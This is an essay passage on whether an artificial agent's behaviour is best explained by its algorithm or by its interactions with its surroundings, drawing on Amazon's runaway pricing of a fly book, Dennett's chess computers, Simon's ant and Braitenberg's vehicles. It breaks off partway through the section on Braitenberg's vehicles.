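# Explaining what an AI agent does: by its algorithm or by its interactions

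## Two ways to explain what a machine did

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess computer or a chatbot that can send email. People explain what an agent does either by its algorithm, which is the procedure it runs, or by its interactions, in which its actions change what it next receives from its surroundings, its users or other agents. Philosophers of mind disagree about which of these explains why the agent acted, and about whether we may describe the agent as believing and wanting things in either kind of explanation.

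A small case illustrates both kinds of explanation. In the spring of 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Eisen kept watching, and Adweek reprinted the pattern he found. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268. Ten rounds are enough to raise the higher price from $2.2 million to $23,698,655.93. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives that figure as the peak, reached on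 April 18, when profnath noticed.

Bordeebook's $23.7 million price for a book about flies has two correct explanations. One is that its pricing rule multiplied the rival's price by 1.270589. The other is that the rival was setting its own price from bordeebook's. Against a shopkeeper who kept the book at $40, the same rule would have set a price of $50.82 and left it there. Neither seller's multiplier looks alarming alone. Prices keep rising only if the product of the two exceeds 1, so the rise depends on both sellers. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 1.001, both prices would have drifted slowly down.

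### Agents, policies and Marr's levels

*Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019) restates the usual textbook definition, in which an agent is anything we can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The environment is everything beyond the sensors and actuators. For bordeebook's pricing rule, it includes Amazon's listings, the buyers and profnath.

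The textbook also separates the "agent function", an abstract description of what the agent does after any sequence of inputs, from the "agent program" that implements it in a physical system. This report calls them the policy and the algorithm. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history of inputs and actions. An algorithm is the step-by-step procedure by which a system turns its inputs and stored state into outputs. Different algorithms can compute the same policy. Because a policy covers the whole history, a single policy can describe an agent that learns, including how its behavior changes with experience.

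"Behaviour" is harder to define. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) reserves the word for "context-sensitive, goal-directed actions" that unfold over time, adapt to feedback and have consequences for people. On this definition, a chatbot's answer to a single question counts as agent behaviour only if it is part of a longer task or exchange, or has consequences for people. The emphasis on time and feedback is useful, but the definition requires goals, and whether machines have goals is disputed. It is enough to define an agent's behaviour as what it does over time in particular circumstances.

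A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, outputs only probabilities for the next piece of text. The software around it picks a piece, feeds it back, and may also run a search or send a message. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that "only systems behave". They infer that mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains a network's outputs by its internal causal mechanisms, may not explain what the whole system does, especially when the system uses tools or consists of many agents.

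The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed the best-known scheme for sorting explanations of information-processing machines. He held that fully understanding such a machine requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because the conditions we expect a bill to meet define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its cost. The middle level is a way of writing the numbers and an algorithm for combining them, such as adding Arabic numerals from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child and a cash register may run the same algorithm on very different hardware. Marr's favourite odd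 example was a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set, that played unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so some phenomena can be explained at just one or two of them. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by hardware. When a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states. But few people would be satisfied with an account that didn't mention that the drawing has two equally plausible interpretations in three dimensions.

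A policy belongs to the "what" half of Marr's top level and an algorithm to the middle level, but it is less clear where interactions go. The "why" half covers the cash register's customers and their refunds, but as standing facts about the task, not as an exchange with anyone in particular. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, places interactions at the opposite end, in Marr's hardware level, which it says lumps together a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the coupling between organism and environment. Marr was explaining devices one at a time, and the fact that their surroundings can be placed at either end of his scheme suggests that it has no proper place for them.

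An explanation of what a system did can also cite how the system came to be, rather than its algorithm or its interactions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to LLMs and treats the training objective as the key to the top level. In one of its examples, GPT-4, now an old model, was asked to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The preferred explanation is that 30 appears more often in written text, and GPT-4's training rewarded predicting text. This explanation includes no step of the procedure inside GPT-4 and nothing from its exchange with the user beyond the question.

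### What the policy fixes and what the environment fixes

The division of labour between agent and environment has an exact form. Suppose that at each moment the agent receives an input e and then takes an action a. Write hₖ₋₁ for the history up to moment k, that is, all the inputs and actions before it. The probability of a whole history of t moments is then

P(e₁a₁ … eₜaₜ) = ∏ₖ₌₁ᵗ μ(eₖ | hₖ₋₁) × π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁, eₖ)

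The sign ∏ means that we evaluate the expression after it for every moment k from 1 to t and multiply the results. The vertical bar means "given". The environment's term, μ(eₖ | hₖ₋₁), is the probability that the next input is eₖ, given everything so far. The policy's term, π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁, eₖ), is the probability that the agent does aₖ, given everything so far and the input it has just received.

Two works define the probability of a history this way, with minor differences in convention. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent moves first in each round. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the environment moves first, as here, but each input is split into a state of the world and a reward.

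Without the μ terms, the formula no longer gives any history a probability. The policy alone gives only the probability of each action conditional on what has already happened, so the probability of any behaviour depends on the policy and the environment together. The algorithm does not appear in the formula because any algorithm that computes π gives the same probabilities.

Suppose a device observes a lamp and presses a button with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off. In a room where the lamp is on 80% of the time, regardless of what the device does, the device presses the button in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of all moments. In a room where the lamp is on 10% of the time, the same device presses it in only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 of them. Someone who knew the device's complete program but not the room could not say whether it would press the button most of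 the time or rarely.

A second device ignores the lamp and always presses with probability 0.74. In the first room, the two devices press equally often. In the second room, the first device presses in 18% of moments, while the second device still presses in 74%. We therefore can't tell which device is at work by counting presses in the first room.

An observer who also records the lamp can tell the two devices apart with a long enough record, because in the first room the lamp-watching device presses in 90% of the lit moments and its rival in 74%. But if the lamp never goes off, a device that presses with probability 0.9 whatever happens produces the same histories, with the same probabilities, as the lamp-watcher. The lamp-watcher's policy also includes what it would do in the dark, but that part doesn't affect the histories because the environment gives darkness probability zero.

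Even a perfect record from every possible room would determine only the policy, not the algorithm that produces it. One way to build the lamp-watcher is to have it draw a number from 1 to 10 at each moment. If the lamp is on, it presses unless the number is 10, and if the lamp is off, it presses only if the number is 10. Another way is to have it copy the lamp 80% of the time and toss a fair coin the rest of the time. Both versions press with probability 0.9 when the lamp is on and 0.1 when it is off. To tell them apart, we would have to open the device, or damage it and see what goes wrong. Marr used a similar approach. Different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information, and he and Tomaso Poggio used this to conclude that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision.

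Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, ran essentially the lamp experiment on trained agents. Each agent had to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze whose floor was either grass or sand. Agent A had trained only in mazes where each floor type was paired with one side for the pill. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and side. In mazes that kept agent A's pairing, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. Then the researchers placed the pill without regard to the floor. When the pill was on the left, agent B still went left with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance. When the researchers changed the floor instead, agent A's choice followed it almost every time, while agent B's stayed near even. Agent A had been choosing by the floor,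 which could not have been discovered by watching it in the original mazes.

The sharp line between agent and environment is an idealisation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls this separation the dualistic model and considers it accurate for an algorithm playing chess or Go, but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and run on hardware inside it. Déletang and colleagues describe a milder problem. An agent can remember something by storing it in internal memory or by standing in a particular spot. In the second case, a step of its procedure runs through the environment, and an explanation that separates what the algorithm did from what the environment did has to assign that step to one or the other.

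### Three claims about interactions

Someone who says we must look at an agent's interactions may mean any of three things. These are easy to confuse, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The *explanatory claim* is that a good explanation of an agent's action must cite its interactions. The fly book supports this claim, since bordeebook's rule alone would explain a price of $50.82 as readily as one of $23.7 million. But whether an explanation is good depends partly on who is asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a neural network varies with what the interpreter wants to do with it, and the same applies to agents. An engineer checking whether the multiplier was mistyped needs the code, and can treat the rival's price as just an input. The claim looks strongest for behaviour that spans many rounds of exchange and weakest for a single output.

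The *constitutive claim* is that which action an agent did, or which belief or goal lay behind it, depends partly on its interactions. Suppose the button rings for a nurse, and nurses come. When the device presses the button, it calls a nurse, but if the wire were cut, the same movement would call nobody. Few people would dispute this, because we name many actions by their effects. People do disagree about whether two devices with identical insides could have different beliefs or goals because they have had different surroundings.

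In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) allows that an AI system's environment may help determine what the system believes or wants. He wants to work out a system's propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, such as believing or wanting that something be so. As evidence, he allows the system's algorithm and computational states, "plus relevant environmental facts". On several of the theories he surveys, an inner state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, now or during training. Suppose a machine with a light sensor has an inner state that a lit lamp switches on. In a house without lamps, where only sunlight ever reached the sensor, the same state would represent daylight on such a theory. Other theories focus on how a system uses its states, and they tie what a state represents less closely to what triggers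 it.

The *evidential claim* is that nobody can find out an agent's beliefs and goals without observing it interact across varied situations. This could be true even if beliefs were wholly internal. It could also be false while the constitutive claim was true, if we could read the agent's inner states directly and knew enough about its surroundings from other sources.

Half of the evidential claim has good support, namely that if we can only watch an agent, we need to watch it in more than one setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a proof. The paper treats an agent's beliefs as whatever follows from a model of the world that accounts for its choices, much as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed for any system we can usefully predict as a rational agent. In the paper's example, a medical AI picks one of two treatments and has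 learned exactly what each does in its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it on people whose blood pressure a second drug holds fixed. The paper describes two models the AI might have, which agree about everything anyone could observe in the usual patients. On one model, once blood pressure is fixed, the first treatment works in 20% of cases and the second in 80%. On the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI would choose the second treatment if it had the one model and the first treatment if it had the other, and we cannot tell from its record which model it has.

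The record often rules out at least one choice. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this, which is roughly easier to meet the more common the new circumstance was in the old data. They assume that the agent always picks what its model rates best. Real agents don't always do this, so in practice an observer should expect to know less than the theorem allows.

None of this shows that such observation is unavoidable, which is the other half of the evidential claim. Déletang and colleagues changed only the maze and the agent's moves, but they note that researchers can also intervene directly on the agent's internal state. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) recommend combining behavioural tests, using new material and careful controls, with study of the internal mechanisms. It is an open question whether studying the mechanisms could ever be enough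 without the tests. Reading the program would be enough for a lamp and a button, but the question is much harder for beliefs and goals.

The claim that interactions explain what an agent did is also ambiguous. It may mean that they explain it *instead of* the algorithm, or *as well as* the algorithm. If the question is what determines behaviour, "instead of" is wrong, because the formula requires the π terms as much as the μ terms. If the question is what to mention, "instead of" is sometimes reasonable. Any two multipliers whose product exceeds 1 would have sent the price of the fly book up without limit, so the exact value 1.270589 does little to explain the runaway price. In other cases, the explanation may leave out the interactions, as with the device that always presses with probability 0.74, since the room makes no difference to how often it presses. Most agents of interest fall between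 these cases, and for them "as well as" should be the default.

The choice of explanation affects how we predict an agent's behaviour, correct it and assign blame for it. An account of the algorithm is little help in predicting behaviour in a new setting unless we know what inputs the setting will supply, and a record of past conduct may mislead us there, as agent A's did. Gazi and colleagues describe this problem in health apps that learn when to send reminders, where the people in a new deployment may differ so much from those in the last one that even extensive earlier data is a poor guide. The explanation we accept also affects where we intervene to correct the behaviour. Bordeebook or profnath could have changed its multiplier or set a ceiling, and Amazon could have held back any listing above some absurd price. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Behaviour*, call understanding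 how AI systems behave essential to controlling them and limiting the harm they do. Blame is the most awkward of the three. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* requires that we be able, in principle, to trace an agent's behaviour to the mechanisms that generate it. The $23.7 million price traces back to two sellers' pricing rules, neither of which would have produced it against a rival who left the book at $40. Citing only bordeebook's rule leaves out profnath and Amazon, while citing only the market it was trading in leaves out whoever chose to multiply a competitor's price by 1.27 with no upper limit.

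## The chess computer: explaining a move by beliefs and goals

We can explain the two pricing programs behind the $23.7 million book about flies without mentioning beliefs or goals, because each program does a single multiplication. A chess computer's calculations are harder to follow. People who play against one say that it wants to trade queens or hasn't noticed a threat, and they choose their own moves accordingly. The chess computer was Daniel Dennett's standard example when he asked what such remarks mean, and he came to think they can be true.

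### Predicting one move in three ways

Suppose you are playing a chess computer. Its rook can take your knight, but one of your pawns would then take the rook. A rook is usually valued at five pawns and a knight at three. The two sides are otherwise level, and nothing else is under threat. Will the computer take the knight?

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies, or stances, for answering such a question. From the *physical stance*, you predict the computer's reply by tracing the effects of your last move through the hardware, using the state of every component and the laws of nature. Dennett thinks this would work in principle, but that for a chess computer it would be a pointless and enormous labour. The physical stance is useful mainly when something breaks. For example, it is the only stance that predicts that the computer won't reply because someone has unplugged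 it.

From the *design stance*, you reason from the program and assume that every part works as designed. Suppose the program tries each legal move, adds up the pieces left on each side and plays the move with the best balance. Taking the knight scores +3 and a quiet move scores 0, so the program takes the knight and then loses its rook. A second program also considers your best reply before adding up the pieces. It scores taking the knight as 3 − 5 = −2, so it leaves the knight alone. You can predict both programs' moves this way if you know how far each one looks ahead and the hardware doesn't fail. But the program has to be simple enough to follow, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

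From the *intentional stance*, you treat the computer as a rational agent. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), later a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes how. You work out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. The computer ought to know that your pawn guards the knight and ought to want to keep its rook, so you can predict, without knowing the program's code, that it won't take the knight with the rook.

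The prediction is wrong about the program that looks only one move ahead. A player who takes the intentional stance assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working, and so will miss any weakness in the design. The stance also often fails to identify a single move. Dennett says that in a typical position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and the stance only narrows the choice to those. It also fails if you are worse than the computer at finding the best move, as every human player is against a modern chess engine. You can be almost certain that the engine will win but have little idea how.

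The right prediction also depends on what information you assume the computer has. Dennett mentions information about you as its opponent, such as that you can't see four moves ahead or that you have a weakness for exchanging knights for bishops. If the computer has that information, its best move against you may differ from its best move against someone else in the same position.

You can take the intentional stance when you play against the computer, the design stance when you rewrite its program and the physical stance when you repair it, without contradicting yourself. In 1971 Dennett concluded only that treating the computer as a believer works. Whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", he wrote, makes no difference to the predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he makes the stronger argument that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if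 the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that it has whatever beliefs we ascribe to it under the most predictive interpretation.

### The queen that came out early

The designer of a chess program once told Dennett what was wrong with a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early" (quoted in Cummins 1986, *Inexplicit Information*). This description is useful to an opponent because bringing the queen out early is usually a mistake. Less valuable pieces can attack it, and the opponent gains time whenever it has to retreat. The designer added that you could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program had no explicit representation, at any level, of anything like "I should get my queen out early".

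Dennett takes the remark to be a true description of the program at a level above its code. The tendency emerges from the program's computations, much as a traffic jam emerges from what individual drivers do, and an opponent can exploit it whether or not it is written into any instruction. A defender of algorithmic explanation can accept this but reply that the tendency still has a cause in the code, which a programmer could trace and change.

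Cummins shows how varied that cause could be. The program might contain a rule that sets the goal of bringing out its most valuable piece whenever certain conditions hold. If those conditions usually hold early in the game, the program will form the goal of bringing out its queen while it runs, even though no line of code mentions queens. Cummins thinks such accidents are all too common. He finds this case boring because the program still represents the goal when it runs.

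In another version, it never does. The program considers moves by its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it has found no acceptable move. Its designer meant this order to keep the queen from moving early. But the designer also made the scoring favor aggressive moves, to suit the later stages of the game, and few opening moves are aggressive enough to be acceptable. The program therefore turns to the queen far too soon.

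Cummins also imagines a program whose tactics aim at early control of the centre of the board and have nothing to do with the queen. The tactics are poor, and strong opponents respond to them in similar ways, creating positions where only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins writes that in this case the goal of getting the queen out is in the environment, and is really the opponent's goal.

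These programs would behave differently in circumstances the designer's remark doesn't cover. If the players exchanged queens early, the program with the rule about valuable pieces might start bringing out a rook. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against opponents too weak to draw it out. Reducing the reward for aggression would fix the program that searches its pieces in order but not the others. Someone who wants to repair the fault therefore needs to know more than the belief the designer attributes to the program.

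Dennett can accept this. He had already compared explaining behaviour by beliefs to taking out a loan, because such an explanation assumes intelligence and the theorist must eventually show how a mechanism without that intelligence produces the behaviour. He says theory builders should move from the intentional to the design stance whenever they can. So he and the defender of algorithms agree that the code contains a cause worth finding. They disagree about whether the computer had the belief before anyone found that cause, and whether it would still have the belief if the cause turned out to have nothing to do with queens.

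Cummins denies that a chess program believes it should deploy its queen early in the game, even if it contains an explicit instruction to do so. The program merely carries out the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. In his view, a system believes something only if it represents it, can use it as a premise in reasoning, and can assess it against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes much closer to meeting these conditions. Cummins's view is a form of *representationalism*, which holds that to have beliefs and desires is to have inner states that carry content and play the right causal role. Dennett's view is a form of *interpretationism*, which holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them.

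The queen example partly supports the explanatory claim, that a good explanation of an agent's action must cite its interactions, but also shows a limit to it. If strong opponents draw the queen out, an explanation must include their replies to show why the queen moves rather than another piece. But if the fault lies in the scoring, the explanation needs to include the opponent's moves only as input, in the form of the current position. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" fits both cases, so we can't use it to decide which explanation we need.

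### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses a test from information theory to answer the objection that a description fitting many different mechanisms is too loose to be true of anything. You can always send someone a picture made of 900 black or white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. The picture contains a pattern if some shorter description also lets the receiver rebuild it, and is random otherwise. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

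His pictures show black bars with various amounts of random error. When 1% of the dots are wrong, the bars are obvious, and "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is a short description. At 50%, the pattern is gone, and mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. Geometry Matters reproduces six checkerboard images from a similar test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. Each image took up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. As the noise increased, the compressed size rose from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally the full 65.

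The test also works on the queen. Suppose we record for 100 games whether the program brought its queen out early, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The list takes 100 bits. If the queen came out early in 97 games, we can write "always, except in games 17, 42 and 80". Allow 20 bits for the rule and 7 for the number of exceptions. Seven bits are also enough to name any one game, since 2⁷ = 128. With k exceptions, the description takes

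20 + 7 + 7k bits.

With three exceptions, the description takes 48 bits, less than half the length of the list. With ten it takes 97 bits, and with eleven it takes 104 and is longer than the list. But this code is wasteful, so the pattern may still exist with eleven or more exceptions. A better code numbers every possible set of k exceptions among the 100 games and gives only the number of the actual set. This keeps the description shorter than the list for up to 21 exceptions. So with 15 exceptions, the pattern would be real on Dennett's definition even if we had tried only the first code and concluded that there was no pattern.

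Often we don't care which games were the exceptions, so "the queen comes out early, with 3% errors" is enough. Someone who had bet a dollar on it at even odds in each of the 100 games would have finished $94 ahead. Dennett uses betting to show why a rough pattern can be worth as much as an exact one. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern with a 33% error rate, and Brown uses a complicated one with a 5% error rate. Over 100 one-dollar bets at even odds, Brown makes $90 and Jones makes $34. But if Brown's calculations take ten times as long, Jones can place 1,000 bets in the same time and make $340. Brown can object that some of what Jones calls noise is really pattern, but Jones can reply that his simpler pattern makes more money.

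These calculations show that the tendency is real, but Dennett needs to show more than that. "The queen comes out early" describes the 100 games without mentioning thought, and in fewer words than "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The longer description is worth using only if it predicts more. For example, a player who believed in getting the queen out would move a pawn of their own that blocked it. If the program does this too, and finds ways around other obstacles, a single statement about what it thinks can replace a list of separate habits. If it does none of this, the designer's remark was only a colourful description of a habit.

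Dennett uses a chess computer built inside the Game of Life to support his broader claim that complete knowledge of a system's mechanism doesn't make explaining it by beliefs and goals false or useless. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. The grid has no other law, and nothing in it is hidden. Yet some arrangements of cells can carry out any computation, so one of them could play chess against itself. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing arrangement with such a computer inside would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer who used only the grid's law could predict the next chess move with certainty, but would have to calculate trillions of cells through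 hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could work out White's most likely move in their head, though they might be wrong because the chess program might be poor or stray cells might drift in and wreck it.

### Observers, thermostats and fictions

If being a believer depends on being predictable, it seems to depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so intelligent that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They could predict everything we do from physics alone, without attributing beliefs to us. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss a real pattern. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss the pattern unless they also noticed that countless other movements, by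 him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works if we do is an objective fact.

This reply supports the claim that patterns exist better than it supports attributing particular beliefs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree on most points but sometimes predict different things, even whether she will kill herself. Each is right in some of these cases, and neither can learn anything from his mistakes that would improve his account. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is Ella's. That is harder to accept for a chess program. If one observer says that it thinks it should get its queen out early and another says that it only wants to attack, a programmer can look in the program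 for a goal about the queen. Dennett would be right to answer that the programmer has switched to the design stance, but that is no reason to ignore what the programmer finds.

The opposite worry is that on this view we attribute beliefs too freely. We can predict, for example, that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett does set a lower limit. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we learn nothing new from this, since we chose the beliefs to fit a lectern that wasn't going to move. He accepts the thermostat as an extreme case, whose beliefs have hardly any content. It has no concept of heat or of boilers, and the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to other equipment.

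Dennett turns the thermostat into a serious believer by adding connections to the world. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition gives its inner states a larger role and reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes. He sees no exact point at which real belief begins. On this reply, attributing beliefs to the thermostat is harmless because those beliefs are nearly empty, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a thing either has beliefs or doesn't. The reply also doesn't address a different kind of doubtful believer, one whose behaviour is as rich as ours but whose workings are trivial, such as the machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up all its replies in a table.

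Dennett's thermostat example is the clearest support in his work for the constitutive claim, that which belief lay behind an action depends partly on the agent's interactions. The thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because someone attached it to that boiler. If it were attached to a water tank instead, its state would be about water, even though nothing inside the device had changed. Dennett says the same holds for people, except that we have so many connections to our surroundings that hardly any other surroundings would fit us. Chess computers are much closer to the thermostat. If another task had the same structure as chess, the same program could do it with new labels on its inputs and outputs, and its states would no longer be about rooks and queens. But this concerns what the states are about, and it doesn't follow that a system needs a history of play to have any beliefs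 at all, since it can be predictable from the intentional stance before it has played a game.

The longest-standing charge against Dennett is instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are useful fictions for making predictions. His 1971 paper gives critics reason to make it, because he says there that his definition of an intentional system doesn't require the system to really have beliefs. He later compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett calls his position mild realism. He points out that astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but that people have only ever got rich by selling those patterns, not by betting on them.

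He also holds that beliefs, understood this way, have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York would believe that lunch was free. Changing what the sign means to people has more effect on the crowd than changing the colour of its letters. Dennett counts a difference that we can vary and test in this way as a cause, even if it appears in no law of physics.

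Jerry Fodor, a leading representationalist, thought that beliefs would be real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matched a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that order in behaviour can come from the combined effect of many small processes, none of which contains that order in miniature. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, though the bird contains no statement of them. This is a good reply to the demand that every belief must have its own inner sentence, but it doesn't show how real a pattern is when the mechanism behind it is nothing like a belief. At the end of the paper, Dennett leaves others to decide whether his view is realism or instrumentalism. Millhouse (2021) also finds the commitment to realism unclear, and proposes a stricter test in which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret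 the system as having it. This test would count against any interpretation that needs a long and contrived translation to make the system fit.

### Explanatory success as evidence

If we explain a system best by viewing it as an agent with beliefs and goals, Christian List says in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), we have good evidence that it really is one. Physicists likewise have reason to believe in gravity because it explains so much, but gravity would exist even if nobody used it to explain anything. Dennett sometimes treats success from the intentional stance as the definition of agency, rather than as evidence for it.

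Agency is the first of List's three conditions for free will. The system must also have alternative possibilities, and its beliefs and goals must control what it does. On List's account of control, a goal causes an action if the system would not have acted that way without the goal, and would still have done so with the goal in similar circumstances. This test distinguishes between Cummins's programs, which the designer's remark describes in the same way. If a program sets itself the goal of deploying its queen, it would not deploy the queen without that goal. The program with poor tactics has no such goal, and whether it deploys its queen depends on how well the opponent plays.

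List doesn't require the underlying algorithm to be indeterministic. Suppose a chess program rates two moves as equally good and picks between them by the last digit of its internal clock. Only one move is possible given the complete state of the machine, including the clock, but both are possible given only that the program rates them equally. List argues that the alternatives relevant to choice are those left open by the description of the system as an agent, and that a deterministic process underneath doesn't remove them. Critics of free will may answer that this description leaves out the detail that determines the choice. He replies that explanations of human choices leave out the same kind of detail, and that economists and historians need those explanations.

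Surprisingly, List does not count the chess computer as an agent. He says we can describe it as a system that passes from each position to exactly one next position by a fixed rule, and that this explains its play as well as talk of choice does. He excludes thermostats for the same reason. In his view, crediting either with agency would be over-interpretation, because an explanation without agency is available and by some standards simpler. This argument works for a thermostat but is doubtful for a chess computer, because a complete table of positions and moves would be far too long to write down. In practice we have to state the rule by saying that the machine picks the move that best serves its objective. List concedes in a footnote that someone might then deny that we have eliminated choice from the explanation. He also allows that a system may qualify as an agent if it is so complex that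 other explanations are infeasible in practice. Dennett said in 1971 that the best chess computers were that complex. Many people would now say the same of language models, or of the AI agents involved in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*True Believers* only partly supports the evidential claim, that we can't find out an agent's beliefs and goals without observing it interact across varied situations. Dennett writes there that only the success of the intentional strategy can confirm that a belief exists. The strategy has to predict what the system would do in many positions, since it may work in one and fail in the next. But a programmer with the code of a simple chess program could check many of these predictions by calculation, without ever letting it play an opponent. So even if having a belief is defined by the success of such predictions, the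 evidence for it need not all come from observing the agent.

List treats successful prediction as one kind of evidence, and his account allows us to look inside the agent as well. For example, take Cummins's program with the rule about valuable pieces. A programmer who already knew how the program stores and uses its goals could search its memory during the first game, before the queen had moved, and find the goal of deploying the queen.

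## Simple robots: the wiring is known and the behaviour still needs explaining

Chess programs are complicated enough that even their designers may not know why one brings its queen out early. Other agents are so simple that we know their whole mechanism, so we can see how much of their behaviour is left to explain.

### The ant on the beach

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, opens *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), by describing an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep little dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, and Simon remarks that an unlabelled sketch of it could show the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat tacking upwind between islands. Yet the ant has only a general sense of where home lies, and it deals with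 each obstacle when it gets there. Simon concludes that the path's complexity is in the surface of the beach and not in the ant.

Suppose an ant walks north towards its nest and, whenever a pebble blocks the way, follows the edge of the pebble to the right until it can go north again. On bare sand its path is a straight line. If it meets forty pebbles, the path has at least eighty turns. Someone describing that path without a map of the pebbles must record every turn, but with a map they need only the rule. By the test Dennett used for patterns, the rule is an excellent short description of the path only when combined with the map.

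The ant's path depends on the ant as well as the beach. A marble dropped in the same place would roll into the nearest hollow. Simon expects a similar path only from another small creature with its home in the same spot. He treats his idea as a hypothesis to test by building a machine with the ant's size, senses and way of moving, giving it a few simple rules and comparing its behaviour with the ant's. The machine could be completely different from the ant at the level of cells and molecules. So he thinks we can largely ignore the fine detail of the mechanism, but the rules are still part of the explanation.

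Simon makes the same claim about people, and defends it by counting most of what a person remembers as part of the environment. Two people who act differently on the same street because they remember different things would then be in different environments. The claim is less convincing here, because any program looks simple if we count enough of its stored data as its surroundings.

### Two sensors and two wheels

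The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed a series of imaginary robots in *Vehicles* (1984), starting with very simple ones. His Vehicle 2 has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel. A wire connects each sensor to one of the motors, and more light on a sensor makes its motor run faster.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor 0.4. Each wheel's speed is 10 centimetres per second times the reading it receives, and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart. If the wires run straight back, the left wheel moves at 8 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 4. The vehicle moves forward at the average of the two, 6 centimetres per second. Because the left wheel is faster, the vehicle also turns right, away from the lamp, at (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second.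 If the wires cross, the wheel speeds are swapped and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at the same rate.

Braitenberg also considered wires that slow a motor down when there is more light. If we set the speed at 10 × (1 − reading), the same lamp gives the results in the last two rows below.

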